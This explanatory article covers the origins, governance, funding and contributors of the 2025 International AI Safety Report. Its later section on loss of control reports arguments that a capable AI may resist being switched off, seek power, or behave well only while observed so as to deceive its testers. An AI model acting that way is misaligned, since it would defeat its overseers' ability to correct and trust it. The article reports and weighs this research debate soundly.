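# The chair, panel and expert authors of the 2025 International AI Safety Report

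## How did the report begin, and what did the UK provide?

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It summarises existing research on what these systems can do, what risks they bring and which techniques reduce those risks, and it recommends no policies. The UK government published the first full edition ("the 2025 report") on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The chair was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and founded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Thirty countries and three international organisations nominated a panel to advise him. Researchers he appointed wrote the text, and a small secretariat, most of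 it inside the UK government, coordinated the work.

### The Bletchley mandate

The idea for the report became public a week before the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 26 October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that governments had no shared understanding of the risks from AI and could not hope to deal with them together without one. He wanted a "truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Its findings count as the standard account of what scientists know about global warming, according to The National (2023).

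The proposal fitted the rest of the speech. Sunak also told his audience that the UK would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. A scientific review would add to that understanding without committing any government to act on it. And he announced the AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing AI models, which went on to host the report's secretariat. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

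On 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of AI risks. Their declaration, which the UK published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), did not mention a report. The next day the UK, as chair of the summit, announced one in a short statement, *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). According to the statement, the countries represented had agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and the UK had commissioned Bengio to chair it. A group of leading academics would support him, and an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives would advise. The report was to summarise existing research within a narrow scope, leave out policy, and be published before the next summit. The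 UK would set up the secretariat.

Two British accounts from the same day differ on how much other countries had promised. Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), said that "the whole international community" had agreed, and that every country had committed to nominate experts, with the support of the UN Secretary-General. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) was more modest. In it, the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative" to deliver a report, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had commissioned Bengio. The summary better matches what followed. The report was a British commission that other governments endorsed and sent people to advise on, and nobody founded an international organisation.

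The plan for the report also changed during that week. In his October speech, Sunak said that experts nominated by governments would publish the report. By 2 November, the nominees had become advisers, and Bengio and a team of academics were to write it. The government gave no reason for the change in either text, but most of the later arrangements follow from it, including the rule that the Chair, not the panel, has the final say on wording.

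### From commission to publication

The project has had five names. Sunak's "State of AI Science" report became the "State of the Science" report at Bletchley. On 1 February 2024 the government renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety. The preliminary version of May 2024 was titled *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and by January 2025 that had become the subtitle of the *International AI Safety Report*.

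In February, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, visited Mila in Montréal, where she and Bengio presented the panel, which had 32 members at that point. The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, described the guiding principles as drawing on good practice at bodies such as the climate panel. The government published the principles the same day in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which scheduled one publication for the second quarter of 2024 and another for the fourth.

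Bengio's group published the Interim Report on schedule in May 2024, in time for the AI Seoul Summit. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the work of 75 experts. The full report was about a month late. The writers stopped work on it on 5 December 2024, and it appeared on 29 January 2025. The summit it was meant for was also delayed. In November 2023, ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that France would host the next in-person meeting a year later, but France held it in February 2025.

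In the eight weeks after the writers finished, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, which beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. In a signed note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) warned readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended and that they should read the risk assessments with that in mind.

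### Who counts as one of the 96 experts

Bengio's foreword credits the 2025 report to 96 experts. The contributors' page lists the same number, excluding the secretariat and the outside reviewers. Counting the Interim Report's contributors the same way shows where the group grew.

| Group | Interim Report, May 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 |
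| Scientific lead | 1 | 1 |
| Lead writer | 1 | 1 |
| Other writers | 15 | 28 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| **Total** | **76** | **96** |

(The Interim Report's stated figure is 75, one fewer than the names on its page. Perhaps someone left Bengio out of the sum.)

Governments and international organisations nominated the panel members. The writers drafted the chapters under the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, and the lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. The senior advisers are established experts who guided and reviewed the drafting. Between the two editions, 23 people joined and three left. The newcomers were 13 writers, seven senior advisers and three panel members. Two of the new panel members replaced the earlier nominees of Kenya and the UK, and the third took a new seat for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

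Many readers will have seen the figure of 100 experts, which appears in the abstract posted with the report's preprint and on the UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, also gave this figure when he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee on publication day (Kyle, 2025), although the foreword he signed with his French counterpart, Clara Chappaz, gives "over 90". The figure of 100 is most likely 96 rounded up, since adding the ten secretariat staff would give 106.

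The 2025 panel has nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, 33 in total. The Bletchley Declaration was agreed by 28 countries. The two additional countries, Mexico and New Zealand, joined the panel in different ways.

The list attached to the declaration of 1 November omits Mexico, but the list attached to the report statement of 2 November includes it, and so has 29 countries and the EU. New Zealand is on neither list, although The Independent had named it among the governments due to attend. A New Zealand nominee, Gill Jolly, was on the panel by May 2024, five months before her country joined the declaration on 23 October 2024. The Bletchley statement allowed this because it offered panel seats to "other partner countries" as well as to those attending.

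Later official descriptions are imprecise about who attended the Bletchley summit. The February 2024 rules provide for 31 nominees, one from "each nation present at the Bletchley Summit", plus one from the UN. There are 31 such nations only if the EU counts as a nation and New Zealand as present. The press release of the same day refers to nations *invited* to the summit, which is probably more accurate. In his letter, Kyle attributes the mandate to the "30 nations present" at Bletchley. The list of 2 November does have 30 entries, but one of them is the EU.

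### What the secretariat did

The UK's largest practical contribution was staff. The contributors' page of the 2025 report lists ten people under "Secretariat", eight at the AI Safety Institute (Baran Acar, Ben Clifford, Ben Snodin, Claire Dennis, Freya Hempleman, Hannah Merchant, Lambrini Das and Rian Overy) and two at Mila (Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme).

The rules gave these people all the administration, along with responsibility for delivering the report on time and to a high standard. Some of that is ordinary office work. Other duties sit closer to the content:

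- They handled the recruitment of writers and advised Bengio on whom to choose, though the choice was his.
- They led the formation of the panel, working with the governments concerned, and convened its meetings.
- They collated the panel's comments on drafts and coordinated the edits that followed.
- They met Bengio regularly, advised him "in all their duties" (as the rules have it), and advised him on making the report suitable for a policy audience.

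They also organised the outside review. For the Interim Report, the secretariat thanked five UK-based organisations for comments, including the AI Safety Institute itself. The 2025 report had a much wider review. Its acknowledgements list 19 civil society organisations from several countries and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The British state also owns the text of both editions, as Crown copyright or Crown-owned copyright. In DSIT's research series, the Interim Report is DSIT 2024/009 and the full report is DSIT 2025/001. The ownership restricts readers very little in practice, because the government released both under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt the material if they credit the source. General enquiries about the 2025 report go to a DSIT address and questions about its content go to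 Mindermann, which reflects the division of labour quite well.

### What it cost

Only part of the report's cost is public. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a procurement notice of 16 August 2024, records a contract with Mila worth £200,000 before tax for a final report and an interim publication. DSIT held no competition, saying that only Mila could supply the service. It dated the contract to the day of the notice, three months after the Interim Report came out, so it is unclear who covered Mila's costs in the first nine months of the project.

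DSIT explained the arrangement more fully the following spring in *International Resource* (2025), a notice of its plan to hire Mila again for the next edition. In it, DSIT described Bengio as "a direct Ministerial Appointment" for 2024/2025. DSIT needed an outside organisation to find, contract and pay the technical writers, designers and copyeditors, and it wanted Mila because the writers had to be accountable to Bengio as Chair. The new contract was worth £720,000, more than three times the earlier one.

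There appears to be no published figure for the secretariat's salaries at the AI Safety Institute, and so no total cost for the 2025 report. The Bletchley summit, by comparison, cost DSIT £27.7 million in the 2023/24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. The Mila contract comes to less than one per cent of that.

### The promise of independence

Bengio thanked the UK for "outstanding operational support" in his forewords to both editions. In both, he also said it was important to him that the government agreed the scientists writing the report "should have complete independence".

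The documents mostly support him. Under the rules, the Chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and text. Paying people through Mila also tied them to Bengio rather than to a British department, assuming the 2024 contract worked the way DSIT later described. But a UK minister appointed the Chair, and most of the staff who advised him on recruitment and passed the panel's comments to the writers worked in a UK government institute. Those arrangements gave officials opportunities to influence the text, but they are not evidence that any official did so.

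The government went further than Bengio, claiming on its page for the 2025 report that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the process, in which government nominees commented on drafts, companies reviewed them, and the Chair and writers, by the government's account, included feedback "where needed". A claim that no government or company had *control* over the content would have been easier to defend.

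## Who decided what the report said?

Bengio settled disagreements about the text. Under the UK government's rules of February 2024, he had the final say, including on the phrasing of the final version. Neither the writers nor the governments that nominated the panel had this power.

### How the rules worked

According to the UK government, the Chair and the panel agreed these rules, so the members presumably accepted a limited role. The process ran like this:

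1. The Chair settles the scope and appoints the writers, along with senior advisers to guide them.
2. The panel meets at least twice during the work, with the Chair presiding, and comments on drafts.
3. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus on the content.
4. If they fail, the Chair decides.
5. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in the report, as footnotes or in an appendix.

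These rules do not let the panel vote on the text, block it or delay it. A panel member can only insist that their disagreement be printed. Writers and senior advisers do not have even that right, although the Chair picks them for their expertise and the report carries their names.

Governments have far more power over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Sunak took as his model, than over the AI report. They help to define the panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and writing the reports. Governments approve the summaries line by line, which Tech Policy Press considers the panel's sharpest independence problem. Bengio's project avoided this problem and moved much faster, producing the Interim Report in six months, while a climate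 report takes years. But because no government had to approve any line of the AI report, governments can dismiss it more easily than a summary they have approved in full.

Official descriptions are a little unclear about who held which powers. The UK government's page for the Interim Report says the panel oversaw the work, but under the rules the Chair oversees it and the panel advises. Both editions also state that the experts writing them, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion". The rules are the better guide because they cover what happens when those experts disagree about the text.

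Bengio's influence on the scope shows in the Interim Report. The UK had announced a report on frontier AI at Bletchley, but the Interim Report covers general-purpose AI instead. In a note at the end, Bengio defended that limit as the right decision, though he conceded that it is hard to separate one type of AI cleanly from the others. He also explained that he and his colleagues had excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited companies to submit evidence for the full edition. The panel had a say too. In his foreword, Bengio thanked it for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later comments on the full draft.

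### The 33 panel members

More than half the members of the 2025 panel worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation. The table sorts them by the affiliations printed in the report.

| Employer | Members | Nominated by | Including |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, public agency or international organisation | 18 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, US; EU, OECD, UN | Saif Khan (US), Amandeep Singh Gill (UN), Mona Nemer (Canada) |
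| University, research institute or advisory body | 12 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, South Korea, Spain, Ukraine | Yi Zeng (China), Balaraman Ravindran (India), Nuria Oliver (Spain) |
| Company | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines | Hiroaki Kitano (Japan) |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Dutch, Rwandan and Ukrainian members belonged to bodies that advise governments or work closely with them, and counting them as officials would raise the number of officials to 21. Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, so his "research institute" label does not imply much distance from the government.

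Several nominees were senior. Gill was the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology. Khan worked at the US Department of Commerce, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. He and Yi Zeng advised on the same text. Kitano is Sony's chief technology officer, according to the UK government's list of members. He and the other two company nominees were already on the panel for the Interim Report, which was supposed to have no private sector input. Bengio probably meant input from outside reviewers, but he did not say so.

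The same list also includes a duty for members to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries. That helps explain why a government might nominate an official rather than a researcher, since an official can bring the report to a minister's attention even if they cannot judge a technical argument about AI models.

### One member's objections

Only one person used the right to print a disagreement in the Interim Report. A page near the end, headed "Differing views", has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, who was then at Science Foundation Ireland.

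In one entry he objected to the tone as "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. In the other entry he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the wider supply of information, and to include the range of regulatory approaches alongside technical fixes. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments, which check how an AI system might affect people's rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and called their absence a significant omission. The other 31 members put nothing on record.

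The 2025 report has no appendix of dissent. Its contents page lists no section for differing views, and the footnotes to its key findings only refer readers to a note by Bengio, though a later chapter could still contain a dissenting footnote. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but the appendix is for members who think the report itself got something wrong. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly has no reason to file a dissent if the text already describes that view fairly. Officials may also hesitate to use the appendix, since readers could take a nominee's objection for a national position.

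Seoighe gave his side of the story the day after the full report came out. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he recalled that Ireland had flagged objections about fundamental rights in earlier drafts, and that "the team in the UK" had dealt with them in later versions. He did not identify the passages that changed. He described himself as a conduit for Irish experts, and named three of them: Barry O'Sullivan, Alan Smeaton and Susan Leavy. Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, joined the project between the two editions. (Seoighe placed her in the core writing group, but the report lists her as a senior adviser.)

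The tone also changed in a way Seoighe would have liked. The introduction to the 2025 report has a new passage acknowledging that AI, in most applications, helps people and organisations to be more effective. The report opens its last key finding with the words "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future", and goes on to warn against fatalism. The Interim Report had made a similar point less prominently. Seoighe claimed no credit for these changes, and other readers may well have made the same complaint. His request for more on regulation apparently had less effect, because the third part of the 2025 report is still about *technical* approaches to managing risk.

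If Seoighe's account of the human rights changes is right, the UK government's claim that no government influenced the content is wrong as worded. He was a senior official of a state agency, his government nominated him, and the text changed after he objected. But he did not control the text. If Bengio had rejected the point, Seoighe could only have had his disagreement printed, as he did in May 2024. Bengio's opinions therefore matter a good deal more than any panel member's.

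### What Bengio believed when the UK chose him

Bengio began his research career in 1986. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data instead of following a programmer's rules. His research included work on "attention", a method that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most. That work led to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. He also worked on AI ethics. He contributed to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

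For most of that time Bengio did not worry about catastrophe. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay about his change of mind, he recalled reading Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI and following the argument without feeling that it applied to his own work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 impressed him more because it seemed to reason better without, as far as he could tell, using any new principle. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between five and twenty years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed the open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an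 AI agent controllable.

By September 2023 he was telling TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity". *P(Doom)*, a page on a prediction market, quotes a July 2023 interview in which he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20 per cent.

His policy views were as strong. In October 2023, the month before his appointment, he and 23 co-authors posted the first version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The paper warned that unchecked AI development could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". It called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for developers to carry the burden of proving that their plans were safe, and for governments to be ready to license or halt the development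 of exceptionally capable systems. *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024, three days after the Interim Report came out.

So the UK knew whom it was choosing. Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, described him as an adviser to both the British and Canadian governments. Bengio's own statement on his appointment, quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, was mild by comparison. He said countries needed to establish "the scientific lay of the land" before they could start to work together.

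### Could he chair a neutral review?

LeCun, an equally distinguished researcher, came to the opposite conclusion about the same technology. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and he appears on neither edition's list of contributors. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he called fears of human extinction "preposterous". He thought large language models were a diversion from the path to human-level AI. He argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that humans have that desire because they evolved as a social and hierarchical species. He also thought engineers could build objectives into an AI system that would keep its output within set limits.

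His main analogy was the jet airliner, which became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note pointing out that thousands of passengers had died along the way. Much of the dispute comes down to that note. LeCun expects people to find the faults in AI and fix them one at a time, as they did with aircraft. Bengio thinks some failures could be irreversible, so that there would be no second attempt, and he points out that nobody has any experience with machines more capable than people. LeCun conceded that working at Meta coloured his opinion to some extent, but he did not soften it. In October 2024, while the writers were finishing the 2025 report, he dismissed the idea that AI would soon threaten humanity as "complete B.S.", as TechSpot reported. (The two men stayed on good terms. LeCun had posted a photograph of himself with Bengio and Hinton the year before,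 VentureBeat noted, with a caption about friends who disagree.)

Someone who agrees with LeCun could fairly object that the UK gave a campaigner for one side the final say over a neutral review. People usually answer this by citing the disclaimer or the rule against policy recommendations, and the disclaimer is the weaker answer. According to the disclaimer, the report does not represent the views of the Chair, any other contributor or any government. That affects how readers should quote the report, but it does not stop a Chair's opinions from shaping it, and the same paragraph confirms that he has ultimate responsibility for the report.

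The rule against recommendations had more effect, because it kept the demands in the *Science* paper out of the report. The 2025 report does mention frameworks that make developers provide evidence of safety before they release a model, which is close to what Bengio wants, but the writers present them as something companies and governments are already developing. The writers departed from the rule at least once, in the conclusion of the Interim Report, where they appealed to the precautionary principle and called for urgent work towards agreement on the risks and more resources for studying and tackling them. Few governments would object to such mild advice. Bengio seems to take care to keep his own advice separate from the report. When he told Transformer in February 2026 that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, he was speaking as a researcher and not as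 Chair.

The better evidence is the 2025 report's treatment of whether people could lose control of AI, the question on which Bengio and LeCun differ most. The report found broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. It described a split over the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest probability that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. That range includes LeCun's view. If Bengio had wanted to use his position as Chair to spread his own estimate, he would probably have left that view out.

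Bengio's views could more easily have influenced the choice of people and the emphasis. Mindermann, the scientific lead, co-wrote the *Science* paper, as did five of the 32 senior advisers: Hinton, Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The other 27 did not, and in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* Bengio described the advisers to the Interim Report as having "a wide diversity of views". A report about risks will read as gloomy whoever chairs it, and the UK and the other countries at Bletchley had asked for one. But Seoighe complained about the Interim Report's tone without objecting to its subject, so his complaint is some evidence that it leaned towards Bengio's side.

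### The note on o3

The clearest example of Bengio's discretion is the two-page note on o3 that he added to the 2025 report. OpenAI announced the model after the writers had finished. He signed the note as Chair and wrote it partly in the first person. It comes before the key findings, several of which have a footnote referring to it. The note mentions R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, so he was still working on it in the month the report was published. It is unclear whether the panel saw the note before it went to print.

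In it, Bengio took the o3 results as evidence that progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He connected them to cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and loss of control, and wrote that the trends could have profound implications for AI risks. A Chair with LeCun's opinions would probably have written something shorter or nothing at all. But leaving the results out would have been worse, because governments were about to discuss the report in Paris and parts of it were already out of date.

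He also hedged. He pointed out that o3 beat many human experts on some tests but not all, that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it would do on open-ended work, and that its abilities could help with defence as well as attack. He wrote that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. He also said he was among the experts who, until recently, had thought o3's result on one test of abstract reasoning was out of reach.

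## Who wrote and advised on it, and where do they disagree?

The 62 writers and senior advisers Bengio appointed disagreed about a great deal. Among the advisers, Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan thinks people should treat it as a normal technology.

### Mindermann and Privitera

Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, worked at Mila under Bengio's supervision, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Sören Mindermann* (2025). He earned his doctorate in machine learning at Oxford with funding from Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sören Mindermann*. He had also worked in Toronto and Berkeley on how machines can learn what people want. His other research ranges from the honesty of language models to health.

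Daniel Privitera, the lead writer, founded and runs the KIRA Center, an independent AI policy non-profit in Berlin, according to Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera*. Philip Fox, another of the writers, also works there and has a doctorate in philosophy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*.

Neither man's post appears in the UK government's rules, so it is hard to tell how their duties were divided. The report's suggested citation lists the two directly after Bengio, followed by the other writers in alphabetical order.

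The ban on policy recommendations applied only to the report, and Privitera and Mindermann both also worked on documents that gave advice. In October 2024, six weeks before the writers stopped work on the report, Privitera and Leicht (2024), in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, complained that other countries were setting up AI security authorities and recruiting technical talent with a determination that Germany showed far too little of. Privitera was also a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*. Mindermann helped coordinate the writing of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of priorities for AI safety research, whose planning committee included Bengio and three of the senior advisers.

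Neither Mindermann nor Privitera seems to have published an account of the drafting. The nearest thing is an interview with Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, in Ali (2025), *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Kapoor, then a doctoral student, led the section on open models, which anyone can download, and based it on a Princeton workshop from September 2023. According to the MIT Media Lab's page on the report, Tobin South led the two sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led the one on copyright. So at least some sections had a single specialist in charge, and Mindermann and Privitera presumably had to make the sections fit together.

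Kapoor told Ali that the contributors had "wildly different opinions". He thought just laying out where they disagreed was useful, because those areas often need more research.

### The 28 writers

The table sorts the writers by the country where their listed institution is based, not by their nationality. It groups Hong Kong with China.

| Country of institution | Writers | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
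| United States | 16 | MIT (3), Stanford (2), Carnegie Mellon (2), Berkeley (2), Epoch AI (2), Princeton, Illinois, New York University, Brookings Institution, Humane Intelligence |
| United Kingdom | 5 | Oxford, Birmingham, Alan Turing Institute, Centre for the Governance of AI, Demos |
| China | 2 | Concordia AI, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Canada, Germany, Netherlands, Switzerland | 4 | Mila, KIRA Center, Maastricht, ETH Zurich |
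| None (independent) | 1 | |

No writer was affiliated with an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Affiliation is an imperfect guide to what someone knows. Chinasa Okolo, for example, works at the Brookings Institution in Washington but specialises in AI in the Global South. The senior advisers included professors at universities in Brazil and Chile, and the panel had members from all three regions, but both groups mostly commented on text that other people had drafted.

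Roughly half the writers are computer scientists. About eight work mainly on policy or governance and five on economics or trends in AI, and Nicole Wheeler works on biosecurity. Several could go in more than one group, such as Okolo, who trained as a computer scientist.

In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio promised more on AI's environmental effects, and the 13 writers who joined after May 2024 included Emma Strubell, known for measuring how much energy it takes to train language models. He also wanted more on the "AI Divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world. The 2025 report has a section on the divide in AI research, but Bengio did not recruit anyone based in the regions with the least access.

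### Would a capable AI stay under control?

Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu joined for the full report; the Interim Report lists neither as an author. Both won Nobel Prizes in October 2024, while the writers were still at work. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to talk freely about AI's dangers. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. His main reason is that he knows of very few cases in which something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. The exception he likes to give is a baby and its mother, and in August 2025 he suggested that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he admitted that he did not know how.

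Stuart Russell of Berkeley made a more precise argument in *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book that failed to alarm Bengio when he first read it. Russell objected to the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective. He argued that the objective will leave out something people care about, and that a capable machine will resist anyone who tries to correct it, because it cannot achieve its objective if it is switched off. He proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want.

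Russell and his colleagues showed why this might work with a simple mathematical model called the off-switch game. A robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let a person veto it. If the action is worth *U* to the person, a robot that decides alone can expect at best the larger of zero and the average of *U*. If it defers to someone who knows *U* and vetoes bad actions, it can expect the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never lower. For example, if the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, deciding alone is worth 0 on average and deferring is worth 5. A robot that is already certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring, so it has a reason to keep the off switch usable only if it is uncertain. The result depends on the large assumption that the person chooses well.

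Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that controlling AI will depend on its goals. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations adopt new tools far more slowly than researchers invent them. They also distinguish capability from power. They argue that a system that misreads its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would have failed at many less important jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They say auditing, monitoring and ordinary security measures would also limit the damage, whether or not the system had the right goals.

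But a system might behave well in unimportant jobs because it is being observed, in which case its record would be very weak evidence of how it would act with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. Russell and Hinton are much less confident that the tests would catch it. This seems to be the main disagreement between the two pairs, more than how clever AI will become.

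Since the report came out, the two sides have moved further apart on policy. In October 2025 Hinton and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would make society more fragile, and would rather make institutions better at absorbing shocks.

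In February 2025 Kapoor told Ali that the debate had shifted from evidence towards speculation about existential risk, but he also warned that companies would take bigger risks if governments explicitly disavowed safety. His contribution to the report concerned *marginal* risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. As an example, he cited a 2023 exercise in which an MIT class showed how a language model could help someone make a bioweapon, and said that all of the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

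### Jobs, rights and power

Acemoglu is sceptical about AI's economic effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that it would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He started from the finding that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work done in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of that within a decade, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He multiplied this share by an average cost saving of roughly 14 per cent to get 0.66 per cent. He then cut the estimate to less than 0.53 per cent, because some tasks are harder for AI to learn than those researchers had tested.

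The 2025 report cites an estimate that today's systems could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies. This is compatible with Acemoglu's estimate, because a job can be affected without being profitable to automate. The weak points in Acemoglu's calculation are the second and last numbers, which he took from studies of much earlier systems. He also left out the possibility that AI speeds up science. If AI improves quickly, his estimate will be too low. In its section on jobs, the report cites some economists who think widespread automation and falling wages are possible within ten years, and others who, in line with Acemoglu, do not think a step change is imminent.

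Other advisers worry more about who holds power over AI. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argued in *The Tech Coup* (2024) that democratic governments have let technology companies take over functions that should belong to the state, with too little accountability. On her view, even a perfectly reliable AI system could do harm by making a public service dependent on a private owner.

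Alondra Nelson was a deputy director of the White House science office when it published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, and had been its acting head for most of that year. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarizes a panel on a newly released AI safety report, probably the 2026 edition. In it, an "Alondra", presumably Nelson, asked for more attention to loss of autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and damage to social cohesion, and argued that these harms compound and so threaten democracy. The 2025 report covers some of these harms, but in separate sections on manipulation of public opinion, jobs and market concentration, which makes it harder to see how they might add up.

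### How the disagreement about control reached the page

Section 2.2.3 of the 2025 report covers loss of control, the subject of a dispute that the writers could not settle, in about ten pages. They first defined it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. They distinguished cases where people hand over decisions and stop checking them from cases where the AI actively undermines control, and spent most of the section on the latter.

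They then divided the problem into whether future AI will be able to undermine control and whether it would use that ability. On the first question, they wrote that nobody can rule out sufficient capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but that such capabilities are unlikely in that time if progress is slower. Hinton and Narayanan could both accept this, because it leaves open how fast progress will be.

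The writers presented Russell's argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, quoting his line "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead" but attributing it in the text only to "one researcher". They also described mathematical models in which most of the goals a capable system might learn in training lead it to seek power. But they said that some of the key models wrongly assume a system is equally likely to learn any of those goals, and that researchers do not yet understand well what it means for such a system to have a "goal". The evidence from training was also mixed. People find it harder to judge an AI's work as its tasks become more complex, yet human feedback had already made models much less likely to produce offensive text.

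The section's treatment of loss of control is fair in many ways, but it presents the sceptics' case less well. It sets out the reasons for worry as a connected argument but scatters the reasons against as caveats. It never explains why a well-informed person might find loss of control implausible. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, that people will not give power to systems that have already failed at smaller jobs, does not appear in that form. Their essay came out too late for the writers to use, but Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was an adviser.

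The section also describes each camp only as "some", so a reader cannot tell whether three or thirty of the 96 experts thought loss of control likely. An anonymous poll of the contributors would have shown how many did, although the officials on the panel might have been reluctant to take part.

### Interests and disclosure

Under the UK government's rules, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The 2025 report prints everyone's affiliation, but its contents page lists no declarations of interest. The secretariat may have collected declarations without publishing them.

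The affiliations listed in the report are incomplete. For example, it lists Ben Garfinkel under the University of Oxford, although he runs the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. GovAI also employed another of the report's writers, Sam Manning, and is listed among the civil society groups that reviewed the draft. None of this is improper, but readers have to piece the connections together themselves.

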